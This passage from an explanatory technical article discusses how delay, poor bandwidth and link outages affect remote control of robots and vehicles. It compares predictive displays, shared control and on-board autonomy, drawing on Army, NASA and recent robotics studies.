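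Frame rate still has a lower limit when the camera is moving. Mellinkoff, Spydell and colleagues asked people to find things worth exploring with a simulated planetary rover, and concluded that operators needed at least 5 frames a second. The rover's top speed was 1 m/s, so at that rate it moved at most 20 cm between frames. A car at 30 km/h would need about 42 frames a second to match that spacing.

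In a US Army simulation, operators searched a route for targets using a semi-autonomous ground vehicle, a semi-autonomous aircraft, a ground vehicle they drove by hand, or all three (Chen, Durlach and colleagues, 2008, *Human-robot interaction in the context of simulated route reconnaissance missions*). The experimenters slowed the video from 25 to 5 frames a second, or added a 250 ms delay between the operator's commands and the hand-driven vehicle's response.

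Neither change significantly affected how well the operators detected targets, though this doesn't mean they drove equally well. Both changes affected how usable the operators judged the system to be.

Detection did clearly depend on which vehicles the operators had. Operators found the fewest targets with only the hand-driven vehicle, probably because driving took so much of their attention. Operators with all three vehicles missed more targets than those with only the aircraft or only the semi-autonomous ground vehicle, and were less likely to finish in time.

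Prewett and colleagues report that hit rates for ground vehicles fell when the video's frame rate dropped. But the 2006 Army review, citing what appears to be an earlier report of the same experiment, describes detection at 5 frames a second as somewhat worse, though not significantly so. Detection probably did fall, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

The pace of the task could explain a small effect. A target that stays in view for 4 s appears in 100 frames at the normal rate and 20 at the slow one, which still gives the operator plenty of chances to see it. The lag could affect detection only indirectly, by making the vehicle harder to drive and leaving the operator less attention for the search. The lag was also only 250 ms, within the range where driving was just beginning to get measurably worse in the later joystick experiment.

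Small effects are also easy to miss. An experiment that tests each person under both conditions needs about 34 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and about 90 for a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The simulation is therefore good evidence against a large loss of targets at 5 frames a second, but weak evidence against a small one.

### Frozen and missing pictures

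Video also cuts out in the field. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined 10 studies of 15 models of ground robot used by soldiers and rescue teams. The robots averaged only 6 to 20 hours between failures, and too little bandwidth for video was a common cause. According to the 2006 Army review, this shortage often caused static and video dropout, which hindered the operators. Communication was worst when buildings or terrain blocked the direct path to the robot.

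However, mechanical and control faults were more prominent. In one of the studies, half the failures came from the parts that move the robot or handle objects, and in another, 54% came from the control system. Mud, moisture and sudden changes of light also degraded the picture at the camera, which extra bandwidth could not fix. These robots are more than 20 years old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current machines, but a dirty lens still degrades video.

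Recent experiments in remote surgery give a better idea of how an unreliable picture affects operators. *VISTA* (2026) reports 75 trials on each of several types of network. Average picture quality was similar on rural 4G (21.9 decibels), a low-orbit satellite link (21.4) and a geostationary link (19.8), measured on a standard scale of how closely a frame matches the original. But operators succeeded in 35% of trials on rural 4G, 71% on the low-orbit link and 12% on the geostationary link.

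In *TeleSim* (2025), operators of a remote robot took 75% longer on a medium-quality network than on a good one, even though the medium network scored slightly higher for picture quality. The score covered only frames that the receiver decoded, so it left out missing frames, and it did not account for delay. An engineer who tunes a link by average picture quality could therefore make it harder to use.

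Freezing can also begin abruptly. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), a study of robots that work inside blood vessels, one video setting aimed to send 30 Mbit/s. When the researchers limited the link to 25 Mbit/s, the picture froze so badly that they left that condition out of their user study. In the remaining conditions, operators' confidence correlated more strongly with their ratings of video quality than with their ratings of delay (0.72 and 0.52 for clinicians). However, an operator with a clear but late picture may be more confident than their performance justifies.

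Surgery involves slower, finer movements than driving, so these success rates don't transfer to vehicles. As recently as 2025, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* described the effect of network faults on operators' control accuracy as unexplored, which made safe limits hard to set.

### Sending less than video

If the link cannot carry even poor video, a vehicle can send still pictures. One colour frame from the camera described above contains 7.4 million bits. Compressed 20 to 1, it takes about 7 s to cross a link that carries 50,000 bits a second. *Operator interface design issues in a low-bandwidth and high-latency vehicle teleoperation system* describes a way to drive with such pictures, in which the operator marks a path on the still and the vehicle follows it without further steering. A path of 20 points takes less than 1,000 bits to send back. But the operator chose the path from an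 old picture, so the vehicle has to detect anything that has moved into the way since.

Another option is to send a simplified model of the surroundings. Pace, Cogan and colleagues (2014), in *Technologies for low-bandwidth high-latency unmanned ground vehicle control*, describe robots that build a detailed three-dimensional scene from video and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The full scene is too large to transmit in real time, so the robot condenses it first. The operator still drives by hand, and Pace and colleagues warn that this method will also fail if the link is bad enough.

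In a comparison that Prewett and colleagues summarise, people searching with a ground robot performed better with a video-based display, but had a better idea of the robot's location and status with a map-based one. Updating the robot's position on a map the operator already has takes very little data, so the robot can send its position along with occasional still images.

The data rate falls most when the robot recognises objects itself and sends only a list of them. If each entry holds a label, a position and a confidence score in 100 bytes, ten entries a second need 8,000 bits a second, less than a ten-thousandth of the rate for the uncompressed video in the first row of the table. The robot can also attach a small picture of each object, or send nothing until its software finds something it rates as important.

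*Five Things You Should Know About Soldier–Robot Teaming*, by Barnes, Jentsch and colleagues, describes Army experiments in which people looked for threats near their own vehicle while also operating a robot. Cues from an automatic target detector, either vibrating or both visual and vibrating, raised correct identifications from 52% to 84%. In a later test, the detector was 60% reliable. When it tended to miss targets, people with less confidence in their ability to concentrate relied on it too much and overlooked targets. When it tended to give false alarms, more confident people ignored it too often, even when it was right.

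These participants could still look at their own display of the area, but an operator who receives only a list has nothing to check it against. A small picture with each entry would let the operator reject a tree labelled as a truck, but it would not reveal a truck that the robot had mistaken for a tree and left out. If the detector finds 18 of 20 vehicles, the operator sees 18 entries and no sign of the other two. An empty list could mean that the road is empty or that mud is covering the camera.

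Close crops also remove the surroundings, which the operator may need to judge what an object is doing. If a robot sends only what it classifies as important, its selection therefore limits which of its mistakes the operator can find.

One partial remedy is to send a complete still at random times, whether or not the robot has found anything. At an average of one a minute, the compressed stills described above would use about 6,000 bits a second. The operator could compare each still with the robot's list for the same moment to spot a blocked camera and, over time, estimate how often the detector misses targets. If the detector missed a target that appeared only between two stills, the operator would not see it either.

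## Can displays and driving aids make up for delay?

Sending less data helps when a link has too little bandwidth, but it doesn't shorten the half-second that a command and the returning picture together spend travelling via a geostationary satellite. When engineers can't remove the delay, they can still help the operator work with it. A predictive display shows where the vehicle should be now, latency protection limits the harm a late command can do, and shared control lets the vehicle use its own sensors to correct the operator's steering.

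### How a predictive display works

Suppose a vehicle's video and position reports take 0.6 s to reach the operator, and commands take 0.3 s to reach the vehicle. The display software starts from the latest report, which gives the vehicle's position, heading and speed 0.6 s ago. From its record of the operator's commands, it selects those sent between 0.9 and 0.3 s ago, which are the ones that have acted on the vehicle since then. It feeds these into a model of the vehicle, runs the model forward by 0.6 s and draws the result.

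For a vehicle at constant speed v and turn rate ω (in radians per second), the path is an arc of a circle. In a time t it moves

forward by (v/ω) × sin(ωt) and sideways by (v/ω) × (1 − cos(ωt))

Moving at 10 m/s and turning at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second, the vehicle is now 6.0 m ahead of its last reported position and 0.36 m to the side, and its heading has changed by 6.9 degrees.

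The operator's most recent commands are still on their way, so the software can also run the model forward by the full 0.9 s. This predicts where the vehicle will be when the next command arrives: 9.0 m ahead and 0.81 m to the side. An operator who steers by that predicted position sees the effect of each turn of the wheel at once and has no reason to add a second turn to the first.

Witus, Hunt and Janicki (2011), in *Methods for UGV teleoperation with high latency communications*, built two displays of this kind for ground robots. One drew symbols on the delayed video to show the effect of the commands still in transit. The other warped the video to show the view from the predicted position.

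### Where the prediction fails

The prediction is only as accurate as the model. *SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation* (2023) lists slippery roads and crosswinds as conditions that make the prediction worse. If the vehicle above slips and turns at 0.16 radians per second instead of 0.2, the displayed position is off by 0.16 m sideways with a delay of 0.9 s. With a delay of 3 s, about three times as long, the error is 1.7 m, or ten times as large.

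Other road users are a harder problem because a display can't predict their movements from the operator's commands. Suppose a car ahead, also travelling at 10 m/s, brakes at 6 m/s². For the next 0.6 s, nothing on the operator's screen shows it. If the display assumes that the car has kept its speed, by the end of that time it shows the car 1.1 m further ahead than it really is. The operator's own braking command then takes 0.3 s to arrive. With or without the display, the remote vehicle therefore travels 9 m, plus the distance covered during the operator's reaction time, before it starts to slow down.

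Jitter makes it uncertain how far to run the model forward. If the software treats a report as 0.6 s old when it is 0.8 s old, it draws the vehicle 2 m behind its true position. Time stamps and synchronised clocks solve this for reports that have arrived, but nobody knows how long the next command will take to arrive. If a command to stop turning arrives 0.2 s later than expected, the vehicle turns 2.3 degrees too far, which puts it 0.8 m off course after another 20 m.

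AI models that generate video might eventually predict the whole scene, including other traffic. In *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) gave five publicly released models nine frames of simulated driving and had each generate the next eight, or about half a second of video. The fastest model took at least 1.3 s per frame, about 20 times too long for live use, and its pictures were badly wrong. The most accurate took 25 s to generate all eight frames. Khalil and Kwon ran the models unmodified on a single graphics card, so faster versions may well be possible. They did not test whether the pictures would help a driver.

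### How much a predicted view helps

Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues (2020) tested a predicted view with 19 drivers in *Evaluation of a Predictor Based Framework in High-Speed Teleoperated Military UGVs*. The drivers drove a simulated military truck round an empty 810 m track, as fast and as close to the centreline as they could. The delays were 0.3 s for commands and 0.6 s for reports, as in the example above.

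Their basic predictor needs no model of the truck. It estimates each signal, such as speed or heading, with the equation

rate of change of estimate = last reported rate of change + λ × (last reported value − the estimate for that moment)

where λ sets how strongly the predictor corrects its past errors. The predictor is itself working from old information, so it can overshoot just as a driver can. With a constant delay, λ times the delay must stay below 1.57, the same limit as in the earlier steering equation. A second version also used a simple model of the truck's steering to improve the estimate of its heading.

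The table combines the published averages for skilled and novice drivers. The distance from the centreline is the area between the truck's path and the line, divided by the length of the track.

| Condition | Time (s) | Average distance from centreline (m) | Average steering-wheel angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 60.1 | 0.77 | 36.6 |
| 0.9 s delay, no prediction | 63.4 | 1.68 | 44.7 |
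| 0.9 s delay, basic predictor | 62.8 | 1.36 | 39.6 |
| 0.9 s delay, predictor with steering model | 61.8 | 1.16 | 39.0 |

The better predictor made up for about half of the time lost to the delay and somewhat more than half of the lost accuracy. It may not have done more partly because Zheng and colleagues set the predictors for the truck's reports to make up for only 0.3 s of the 0.6 s delay, to keep the estimates steady.

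The University of Michigan's Automotive Research Center, which ran the project with the US Army, reports larger gains. Its project page, *Improving Mobility through Latency Compensation in Teleoperated Ground Vehicles*, says the predictor cut time, error and steering effort by "around 50% or more". That is roughly the share of the performance lost to delay that the predictor recovered. The actual reductions were about 2% in time, 31% in error and 13% in steering effort.

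The track had no traffic, so the experiment didn't test the predictor where it should be weakest. Zheng and colleagues also excluded three participants. Two of them still struggled after an hour's training, especially with delay and no prediction, and they might have been the people who most needed help.

In another test, by Dybvik, a simple predictive display improved the performance of 57 participants by 20%, according to *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022).

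Zheng and colleagues also tried a varying delay and found no significant difference from a constant one. But the variation was small, with a standard deviation of less than a tenth of the average, and the simulator gave the predictors the exact delay of each message, which a real system would have to measure. Some test rigs deliberately remove jitter. The one in *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (2026) monitors a link with a typical round trip of 21 ms and adds enough delay to bring it to 3 s.

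### Docking a robot from 7,450 km away

In *Demonstration of Space Robot Teleoperation over a Lossy and Delayed Network*, Jang, Marchesini and colleagues (2026) dealt with a much less predictable link, controlling a robot in Stockholm from Seoul over the internet. The robot floats on air bearings over a flat floor, so it drifts almost without friction, like a spacecraft. A program in Seoul computed the commands, so the demonstration tested prediction but not a human operator.

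With each report of its position and speed, the robot sent the number of the last command it had applied and a list of recent command delays. The program in Seoul used these to simulate several possible futures, each with different arrival times for the commands still in transit. It then looked for one new command that would move the robot towards its target in all of them and was as close as possible to the one an ordinary controller would have sent.

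Jang and colleagues first compared this method with the ordinary controller in simulation. The table gives the typical (root mean square) position error in centimetres. In every row except the first, the simulated network also lost 20% of messages.

| Command delay | Holding still, with prediction | Holding still, without | Following a circle, with prediction | Following a circle, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
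| None | 2.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| 100–200 ms | 2.2 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 11.8 |
| 200–400 ms | 2.4 | 21.2 | 10.4 | 32.6 |
| 300–600 ms | 3.2 | 61.8 | Failed | Failed |

Prediction made little difference to how well the robot held still at the shortest delays, but a very large difference at longer ones. At the longest delays, neither controller could follow a circle only 1 m across, even at 30 s per lap.

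The delay on the real link was usually between 100 and 200 ms, but every 3 to 5 s the connection stalled for up to a second. The robot first lined itself up 50 cm from the docking station, then docked, which required an accuracy of a few centimetres. It succeeded even though the method assumes that each delay is independent of the last, while the real delays came in clusters. The two controllers were compared only in simulation, so nobody knows whether the ordinary controller would have docked as well.

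*New experiment could enable safer work in space* (2026), an article from KTH, the Stockholm university that built the robot, presents the work as a step towards operators on the ground making repairs in orbit. The method could accept joystick commands from a person instead of commands from the ordinary controller. That version needs its own test because a person might react to the corrections in ways that a program does not.

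### Limiting the damage from late commands

Latency protection changes how the vehicle responds to commands without changing the operator's view. Witus and colleagues' version had three parts. The first filtered the joystick signal to remove sudden jerks whose effect the operator would not see until later. However, a smoothed signal lags behind the original. Zheng and colleagues filtered steering commands to reduce noise, and a simple filter with their setting of 1 Hz delays slow movements by about 0.16 s.

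The second part reduced the maximum speed and turn rate as the delay grew. To see how such a limit might work, suppose a vehicle must stop within 10 m of where it was when a hazard appeared. It brakes at 5 m/s² and the operator takes 1 s to react. With a round-trip delay d, the highest safe speed v satisfies

v × (1 + d) + v²/10 = 10

This allows 22 km/h with no delay, 18 km/h with 0.5 s, 15 km/h with 1 s and 8.5 km/h with 3 s. Driving more slowly also makes steering more stable. At half the speed, a vehicle at the same angle to its path moves sideways half as fast, so the operator can tolerate about twice the delay before starting to overshoot.

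Sheik-Nainar and colleagues tested automatic speed adjustment in 2005 with a simulated rover, and it improved navigation when people drove the rover directly. The trip takes longer with this adjustment, however, and a vehicle under fire may be safer moving fast, even with imprecise steering.

The third part was an emergency stop. The robot stopped when the operator's commands and the video were out of phase, for example when the operator was steering right while the screen still showed a left turn. One of Adams's students got into this state with a 3 s delay. Stopping keeps the vehicle from swinging further and further off course. But with any delay, the video briefly shows the old turn after the operator starts a new one, so the software has to tolerate some mismatch to avoid stopping the robot at every bend.

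Witus and colleagues demonstrated their methods on a PackBot 510, a bomb-disposal robot that the US military was already using. The demonstration showed that the methods run on real hardware, but not how much each one helps.

### Letting the vehicle correct the steering

Shared control handles the braking car better than a predictive display can, because the vehicle's sensors detect the car without waiting for the link. In a typical design, the on-board computer predicts where the operator's latest command would take the vehicle over the next second or so. If the path is clear, the vehicle carries out the command. If not, the computer finds the closest command that avoids the obstacle. It repeats this calculation several times a second.

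The Automotive Research Center's *Teleoperation with Semi-Autonomous Behaviors and Latency* describes a project in which the University of Michigan and the US Army studied this approach from 2014 to 2016. In one experiment, 20 people drove a simulated robot among obstacles for two minutes at a time, looking for small lettered boxes, with a round-trip delay of 400 or 800 ms. The robot could sense obstacles up to 4 m away but could not recognise the boxes.

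Shared control reduced collisions at delays of both 400 ms and 800 ms, and by more at 800 ms. At 400 ms, it only slightly increased the area people searched. Without shared control, raising the delay from 400 ms to 800 ms reduced the area searched by about four times the size of that increase. Shared control helped much more at 800 ms. Some collisions still happened because the on-board software used a simplified model of how the robot moved.

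The researchers expected a further gain from running the software at the operator's station, where it would receive joystick commands immediately, although it would have to estimate the robot's position and surroundings from old reports. In a second experiment, 20 people searched 2.8% less area with this version than with the on-board one and had more collisions. At a delay of 400 ms, however, more of them strongly agreed that they could easily control events with this version than with the on-board one. The predicted path on their screens responded at once, which may have made the control feel better than it was.

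Giving the robot more of the steering did not always help either. In one version, people used a joystick to move a waypoint ahead of the robot, which then drove towards it. They searched 6.5% less area than with ordinary shared control, about the same loss as the extra 400 ms of delay caused. Many of them found the waypoint hard to control with a gamepad, so a mouse or touchscreen might have changed the result.

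In an earlier study, *Analysis of the effects of time delays on the teleoperation*, Sanders (2009) compared people driving a real robot by joystick with and without help from its sensors. In simple surroundings, they sometimes did better without the help, though failures increased as he added delay. In complicated surroundings or with longer delays, they did better with it. Sanders suggests varying the amount of help to suit the conditions. In the Michigan results, help also became more valuable as delay grew, but it had some benefit even at 400 ms.

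### When nothing gets through

A predictive display can keep drawing a vehicle after the link fails, but the drawing soon stops being useful. If the display's estimate of the turn rate is wrong by 0.01 radians per second, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s will be about 5 m to one side of its predicted position after 10 s. The operator's new commands also do not reach the vehicle while the link is down.

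A good command becomes dangerous if the vehicle keeps following it for too long. Suppose a floating robot like the one in Stockholm receives a command to accelerate at 0.05 m/s² and then receives nothing more. The thrust moves it an extra 2.5 cm in 1 s, which might not ruin a docking, but more than 60 cm in 5 s. Latency protection can stop a ground robot before it moves too far, if it is somewhere safe to stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air and needs another plan.

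With shared control, the vehicle can still avoid obstacles during an outage because its sensors work without the link. But it no longer gets direction from the operator, so it can't complete the task unless it has enough on-board autonomy to do so alone. The Michigan robot could have avoided the barrels without its operator, but it could not have recognised a box or decided which part of the area to search next.

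## When does on-board autonomy beat remote control?

Shared control still needs someone to steer. The alternative is to give the machine a whole task, such as grasping a handrail or driving to a rock, and let it make every correction itself. Delay then matters very little, but the machine makes mistakes that a person would avoid. Autonomy is the better choice when those mistakes do less harm than the delay would.

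### Where the two curves cross

The move-and-wait task described earlier takes an operator 60 s plus 12 waits, or 60 + 12d seconds with a delay of d seconds. Suppose a machine does the same task in 120 s at any delay, but one time in ten it makes a mistake that takes another 60 s to correct. On average, it takes 120 + 0.1 × 60 = 126 s. The operator and the machine are equally fast when

60 + 12d = 126

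so the curves cross at a delay of 5.5 s. With a shorter delay the operator is faster, and with a longer one the machine is. Sending the order and receiving the final report adds one round trip to the machine's time, which moves the crossover only to 6 s.

A correction can take the same 60 s at any delay if the machine simply tries again. If the operator has to redo the task by hand, the correction itself takes 60 + 12d seconds. For a machine that takes A seconds and fails with probability p, autonomy is then faster when

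60 + 12d > A / (1 − p)

The table gives the crossover delay for better and worse machines, ignoring the extra round trip.

| Machine's time (s) | Chance of a mistake | Crossover if a correction takes 60 s | Crossover if the operator redoes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5% | 2.8 s | 2.9 s |
| 120 | 10% | 5.5 s | 6.1 s |
| 180 | 10% | 10.5 s | 11.7 s |
| 120 | 50% | 7.5 s | 15 s |
| 120 | 90% | 9.5 s | 95 s |

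For a reliable machine, speed matters most, and taking an extra minute moves the delay at which autonomy starts to beat remote control by about 5 s. For an unreliable one, who makes the correction matters much more. A machine that fails nine times in ten and needs an operator to redo its work is not worth using until the delay exceeds a minute and a half, because the operator must work over the same slow link.

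The model counts every mistake as lost time, which is wrong if a mistake wrecks the vehicle. It also assumes that delay slows operators without making them fail, so it overestimates how well remote control works. In *ExtremControl* (2026), people controlled a humanoid robot that copied their movements. As the experimenters added delay, the time to stack cubes rose only from 7.6 to 10.1 s, but the share of ping-pong balls that the robot returned fell from 80% to 20%. An autonomous robot that could return half the balls would do worse than the operator at the shortest delay and better at the longest.

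### A crossover measured on a robot

In *Towards Supervising Remote Dexterous Robots Across Time Delay*, NASA engineers Hambuchen, Bluethmann and colleagues compared the two methods on Robonaut, a humanoid robot built to use astronauts' tools. The task was to grasp a fixed handrail like those on the outside of the International Space Station. An operator first controlled the robot by hand, with and without a 2 s delay, and then the robot did the task itself using its stereo cameras and force sensors.

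| Method | Time (s) | Greatest force (newtons) | Total force over time (newton-seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, no delay | 25 | 117 | 542 |
| By hand, 2 s delay | 48 | 137 | 1,308 |
| Automatic | 35 | 28 | 330 |

If the operator's time rises linearly between the two delays, it reaches the robot's 35 s at a delay of about 0.9 s. This estimate is rough because two points can't show whether the rise is linear. Still, the crossover comes much earlier than in the illustrative example, mainly because the robot took only 10 s longer than an operator with no delay.

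The autonomous robot used less force than the operator, both with and without a delay, and so caused less wear and tear (last column). However, the operator worked by sight alone and might have gripped more gently with touch feedback through the controls. If protecting the handrail matters as well as saving time, autonomy therefore becomes the better choice at a shorter delay.

Hambuchen and colleagues also tried a way to command the robot without stopping to type. A supervisor wearing a headset and gloves reached for a handrail in a virtual copy of the scene. Software recognised which handrail the supervisor was reaching for, typically about 5 s before the movement ended, and commanded the robot to grasp it. The supervisor could then start the next step while the robot caught up.

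The experiment included three trials at each of four delays (2, 5, 7 and 10 s). The software chose the right handrail every time, and the supervisor was no slower at longer delays. The published ratios imply that the robot took about 25 s to reach and grasp at both 2 and 10 s of delay, consistent with the nearly flat curve assumed for autonomy in the model. But the conditions were easy, with an experienced supervisor, handrails in their expected places and no departures from the plan.

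### Does automation reduce the penalty?

Luck, McDermott and colleagues (2006) studied people driving an unmanned ground vehicle over a delayed link in *An investigation of real world control of robotic assets under communication latency*. According to a review by Prewett and colleagues, two studies in the paper varied the length of the delay and whether it was constant. The review describes the vehicle as a simulator, although the paper's title refers to real-world control. Drivers were slower and made more errors with longer delays, and were more efficient when the delay was constant. However, one other experiment in the review found more errors under a constant delay.

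If Luck and colleagues' result is typical, jitter favours autonomy, because a machine that corrects itself on board does not have to wait out the delay. An operator who always waits for the longest possible delay, which was a third above the average in the earlier example, reaches the 126 s crossover at an average delay of about 4.1 s instead of 5.5 s.

The summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it doesn't show where autonomy starts to outperform remote control. The Michigan experiments described earlier are better evidence that automation reduces the penalty from delay, because shared control helped much more at 800 ms than at 400 ms, though they involved only one simulated robot and two delays. Storms and Tilbury (2018) wrote in *A New Difficulty Index for Teleoperated Robots Driving through Obstacles* that little work had investigated factors such as delay,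 automation and the character of the environment.

### NASA's limits of 2 and 10 seconds

Few studies have measured the delay at which autonomy starts to outperform remote control, so engineers have used rules of thumb. In *Forming Human-Robot Teams Across Time and Space*, Hambuchen, Burridge and colleagues (2012) divide delays into three bands. Below 2 s, an operator can control the robot by hand. Between 2 and 10 s, a person can still interact with the robot in real time, but the robot needs some autonomy. Above 10 s, it usually needs full autonomy.

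These limits come from the paper's background section, not its experiments. The source cited for the 10 s limit is *Supervising Remote Humanoids Across Intermediate Time Delay*, an earlier Robonaut paper on delays of seconds, which it contrasts with the minutes of delay to Mars. A paper on how the Mars rovers navigate is cited nearby for software that predicts an operator's intentions. Hambuchen and colleagues probably swapped the two references. If so, the 10 s limit is based on experience with delays of many minutes, which is weak evidence about what happens at 11 s.

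People have controlled machines by hand with delays well over 2 s. In 1999, operators on the ground used a robot arm on the Japanese satellite ETS-VII to put a peg in a hole, with force feedback and a 7 s delay. In *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies* (Litaker, Li and colleagues, 2024), operators drove a simulated Moon rover through craters and boulder fields.

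| Delay (s) | Average speed (km/h) | Time to drive 6 km |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 1 h 51 min |
| 4 | 2.56 | 2 h 21 min |
| 6 | 2.03 | 2 h 57 min |
| 8 | 1.76 | 3 h 25 min |

Operators completed the routes at every delay, but at 8 s they drove only 54% as fast as they did without delay. The real effect of delay is probably larger, because operators had about half an hour's training for the tests at 0 and 4 s but about three hours at each of the longer delays, when they also had a display of the rover's predicted path.

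A rover that drove itself at an average of 2 km/h, including the time lost to its mistakes, would be faster than these operators at delays just over 6 s. That advantage may not justify building one, because NASA required the rover to cover 6 km in 24 hours under remote control, and the operators could do that in less than four hours even with the longest delay. However, workload rose with delay, and a person can't drive like that all day.

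The delay that remote control can tolerate varies from machine to machine. O'Brien (1996), in *Task-level Control for Networked Telerobotics*, compares the delay with the machine's time constant, a measure of how quickly it responds to a command. A delay of 2 s hardly matters if the time constant is 30 s, but is overwhelming if it is 0.5 s. This helps explain why a slow lunar rover can be driven with a delay of 8 s, while Thirtyacre's fighter pilots began losing control of their aircraft at less than 2 s. NASA's bands are a reasonable starting point for slow space robots, but a drone pilot should expect to need autonomy at much shorter delays.

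### What an operator can hand over

Supervisory control saves time only if the operator can give the next order before seeing the result of the last. According to Sheridan, as reported by O'Brien, this kind of control can tolerate delay if each order accomplishes a large enough part of the job, the surroundings change slowly, and the machine is trustworthy.

Hambuchen and colleagues' 2012 paper describes field tests of tasks that do and do not meet these conditions. The robot stored a queue of orders on board, and the operator's display simulated all the orders it had not yet completed, so the operator could plan the next drive from the robot's expected position. In a 2007 test in Arizona, a rover with a 10 s delay drove between nine points and made observations at each, and the delay never left it idle.

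Another rover, K-10, accepted only relative commands, such as "move ten metres ahead". If it finished one drive facing 5 degrees off course, the next 10 m would take it almost 0.9 m to one side, and later errors would add to that. The operator therefore sent one command at a time, and K-10 often stood still for the full 10 s between drives. Centaur, another NASA robot, avoided this problem by accepting destinations as fixed positions on a map.

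The operator also had to return to move-and-wait when docking a rover with a charging station, because a small error could cause a collision. In a 2011 test with a delay of 100 s, geologists queued drives successfully but could not queue camera movements, because they had to see each picture before deciding where to point the camera next. This kind of exploration needs a person close by or a machine that can identify interesting targets.

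In 2010, the team drove a larger rover 8.7 km in 8.65 hours with a 10 s delay, giving it a new destination about every 50 m. They estimate that move-and-wait would have taken 12 hours, assuming the rover would have stood still for 60 s of planning and 10 s of waiting for data for each of the roughly 174 drives. Planning would have added 2.9 hours and waiting 29 minutes. Most of the estimated time saving therefore came from planning each drive while the rover was still making the previous one, which would save time even without a delay.

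### How long a machine can go without its operator

The crossover model no longer helps when a link fails completely, because there is no meaningful delay. The useful measure is then neglect tolerance, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) developed in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* for operators who divide their attention between several robots. They define it as the combination of the neglect time, which is the expected time before performance drops below a chosen level, and the time an operator then needs to restore performance.

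How well a robot performs after its operator turns away depends on its autonomy. A teleoperated robot can start at a very high level, but its performance collapses almost immediately. A fully autonomous robot starts lower and stays there. Robots with partial autonomy lie in between and get gradually worse. Clutter and junctions shorten the neglect time, which is how long a robot can be left alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, because they give the robot more chances to go wrong.

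How long an operator can leave a robot unattended depends on the level of performance the operator chooses to accept. If performance starts at 100% and falls by one percentage point a second, an operator who requires 80% can leave the robot for 20 s, while one who accepts 50% can leave it for 50 s. The same robot may therefore perform acceptably through an outage while surveying an empty field but not while driving near people.

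An outage can also begin after the robot has gone some time without attention. Suppose the robot's neglect time is 60 s, the operator checks it every 40 s, and the operator needs 5 s to understand the situation after the link returns. The robot can tolerate an outage of 55 s if the link fails just after a check, but only 15 s if it fails just before the next one. Checking every 20 s would raise this worst case to 35 s without any change to the robot.

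Average neglect time can be misleading for planning outages because the robot will sometimes need help much sooner. An alarm can also bring back an operator who is busy elsewhere, but it can't reach the operator when the link is down. Planners should therefore look at the shortest neglect times measured in realistic conditions without letting the robot call for help.

A queue of orders can extend neglect time. At the average speed in the 2010 rover test, each 50 m drive took about three minutes, so three queued drives would occupy the rover for about nine minutes. But the orders are useful only while they still make sense. The rover also needs to avoid obstacles and stop safely without help, even when the link works, because the operator can't respond in less than one round trip.

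### Driverless cars that ask for help

The robotaxi companies described earlier generally have remote staff advise their cars instead of driving them, even over links with average one-way delays as short as 100 ms. This suggests that in traffic, autonomy can be the better choice even when the delay is a fraction of a second. But the companies also have another reason to choose autonomy, since a car that drives itself needs less of a person's time.

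Delay matters much less when the vehicle asks a person a question than when the person drives it remotely. Waymo's one-way delay is 150 ms for US staff and 250 ms for staff overseas. If someone takes 10 s to look at the scene and answer, the whole exchange takes 10.3 s with US staff and 10.5 s with overseas staff, a difference of about 2%.

By the time a remote supervisor's answer arrives, the picture it is based on is more than 10 s old, and the supervisor's thinking time adds more to that delay than the link does. A car told that "the road is clear" should therefore check with its own sensors that this is still true before moving. Answers such as "that is a parked lorry, so go round it" stay valid for longer, because they identify an object and leave the timing to the car.

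Tesla's exception for slow remote driving fits the crossover model too. A stuck car may need a manoeuvre that its software can't plan, and at low speed a remote driver can correct mistakes before they become serious. Without a link, nobody can answer queries from the software or drive the car remotely, so it has to pull over safely by itself.

### When the scene is unfamiliar

Autonomy tends to fail in unfamiliar situations, where a person's judgement is most useful. In 2014, Pace and colleagues argued that many real problems needed an understanding of context that robots would lack for the foreseeable future, so people would have to control some parts of a mission. Autonomy can also fail in difficult surroundings. Prewett and colleagues summarise an experiment by Chen and Joyner in which manual control outperformed semi-autonomous control when the area around the targets was crowded.

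Recent AI models still have this weakness. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a type of AI that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In simulation, the model succeeded less often the further they moved an object from its position in the training data. With a person's help, the success rate stayed high over larger distances.

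Thirteen people also used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup, watching through a webcam. The model alone succeeded in 8.3% of attempts, and people steering by hand succeeded in 34.5%. When a person could take over from the model at any moment and then let it continue, the success rate was 77.4%. The objection is therefore right that the machine needed help, but it doesn't follow that a person should do the whole job.

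That help depended on an almost perfect link. Commands took about 15 ms to reach the arm, and people were in control 44% of the time. If the link worked throughout half the attempts and was dead throughout the rest, the combined system would succeed in about 43% of all attempts. Steering by hand would succeed in only about 17%, because nobody can steer without a link. But the combined system would still fail in more than nine out of ten attempts without a link.

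A robot depends less on the link if it can correct some of its own mistakes and needs human help only with the rest. Farrell, Strawser and Hambuchen tested this with Robonaut 2, which removed a cargo bag from a mock-up of a supply spacecraft after a single command. It succeeded 80% of the time with no human involvement and 95% with limited help. People therefore rescued about three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have failed, without continuously steering the robot. However, the robot's designers had prepared it for this task, and an unfamiliar one would be harder.

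During an outage, nobody can steer the machine, so it must either act on its own or wait. A rover on the Moon can often wait for hours, so an unfamiliar scene mainly delays it. If waiting is possible, a machine with an 80% chance of success should act only if a failure would do less than four times as much harm as a success would do good. With an 8.3% chance, a success would have to do more than 11 times as much good as a failure would do harm.

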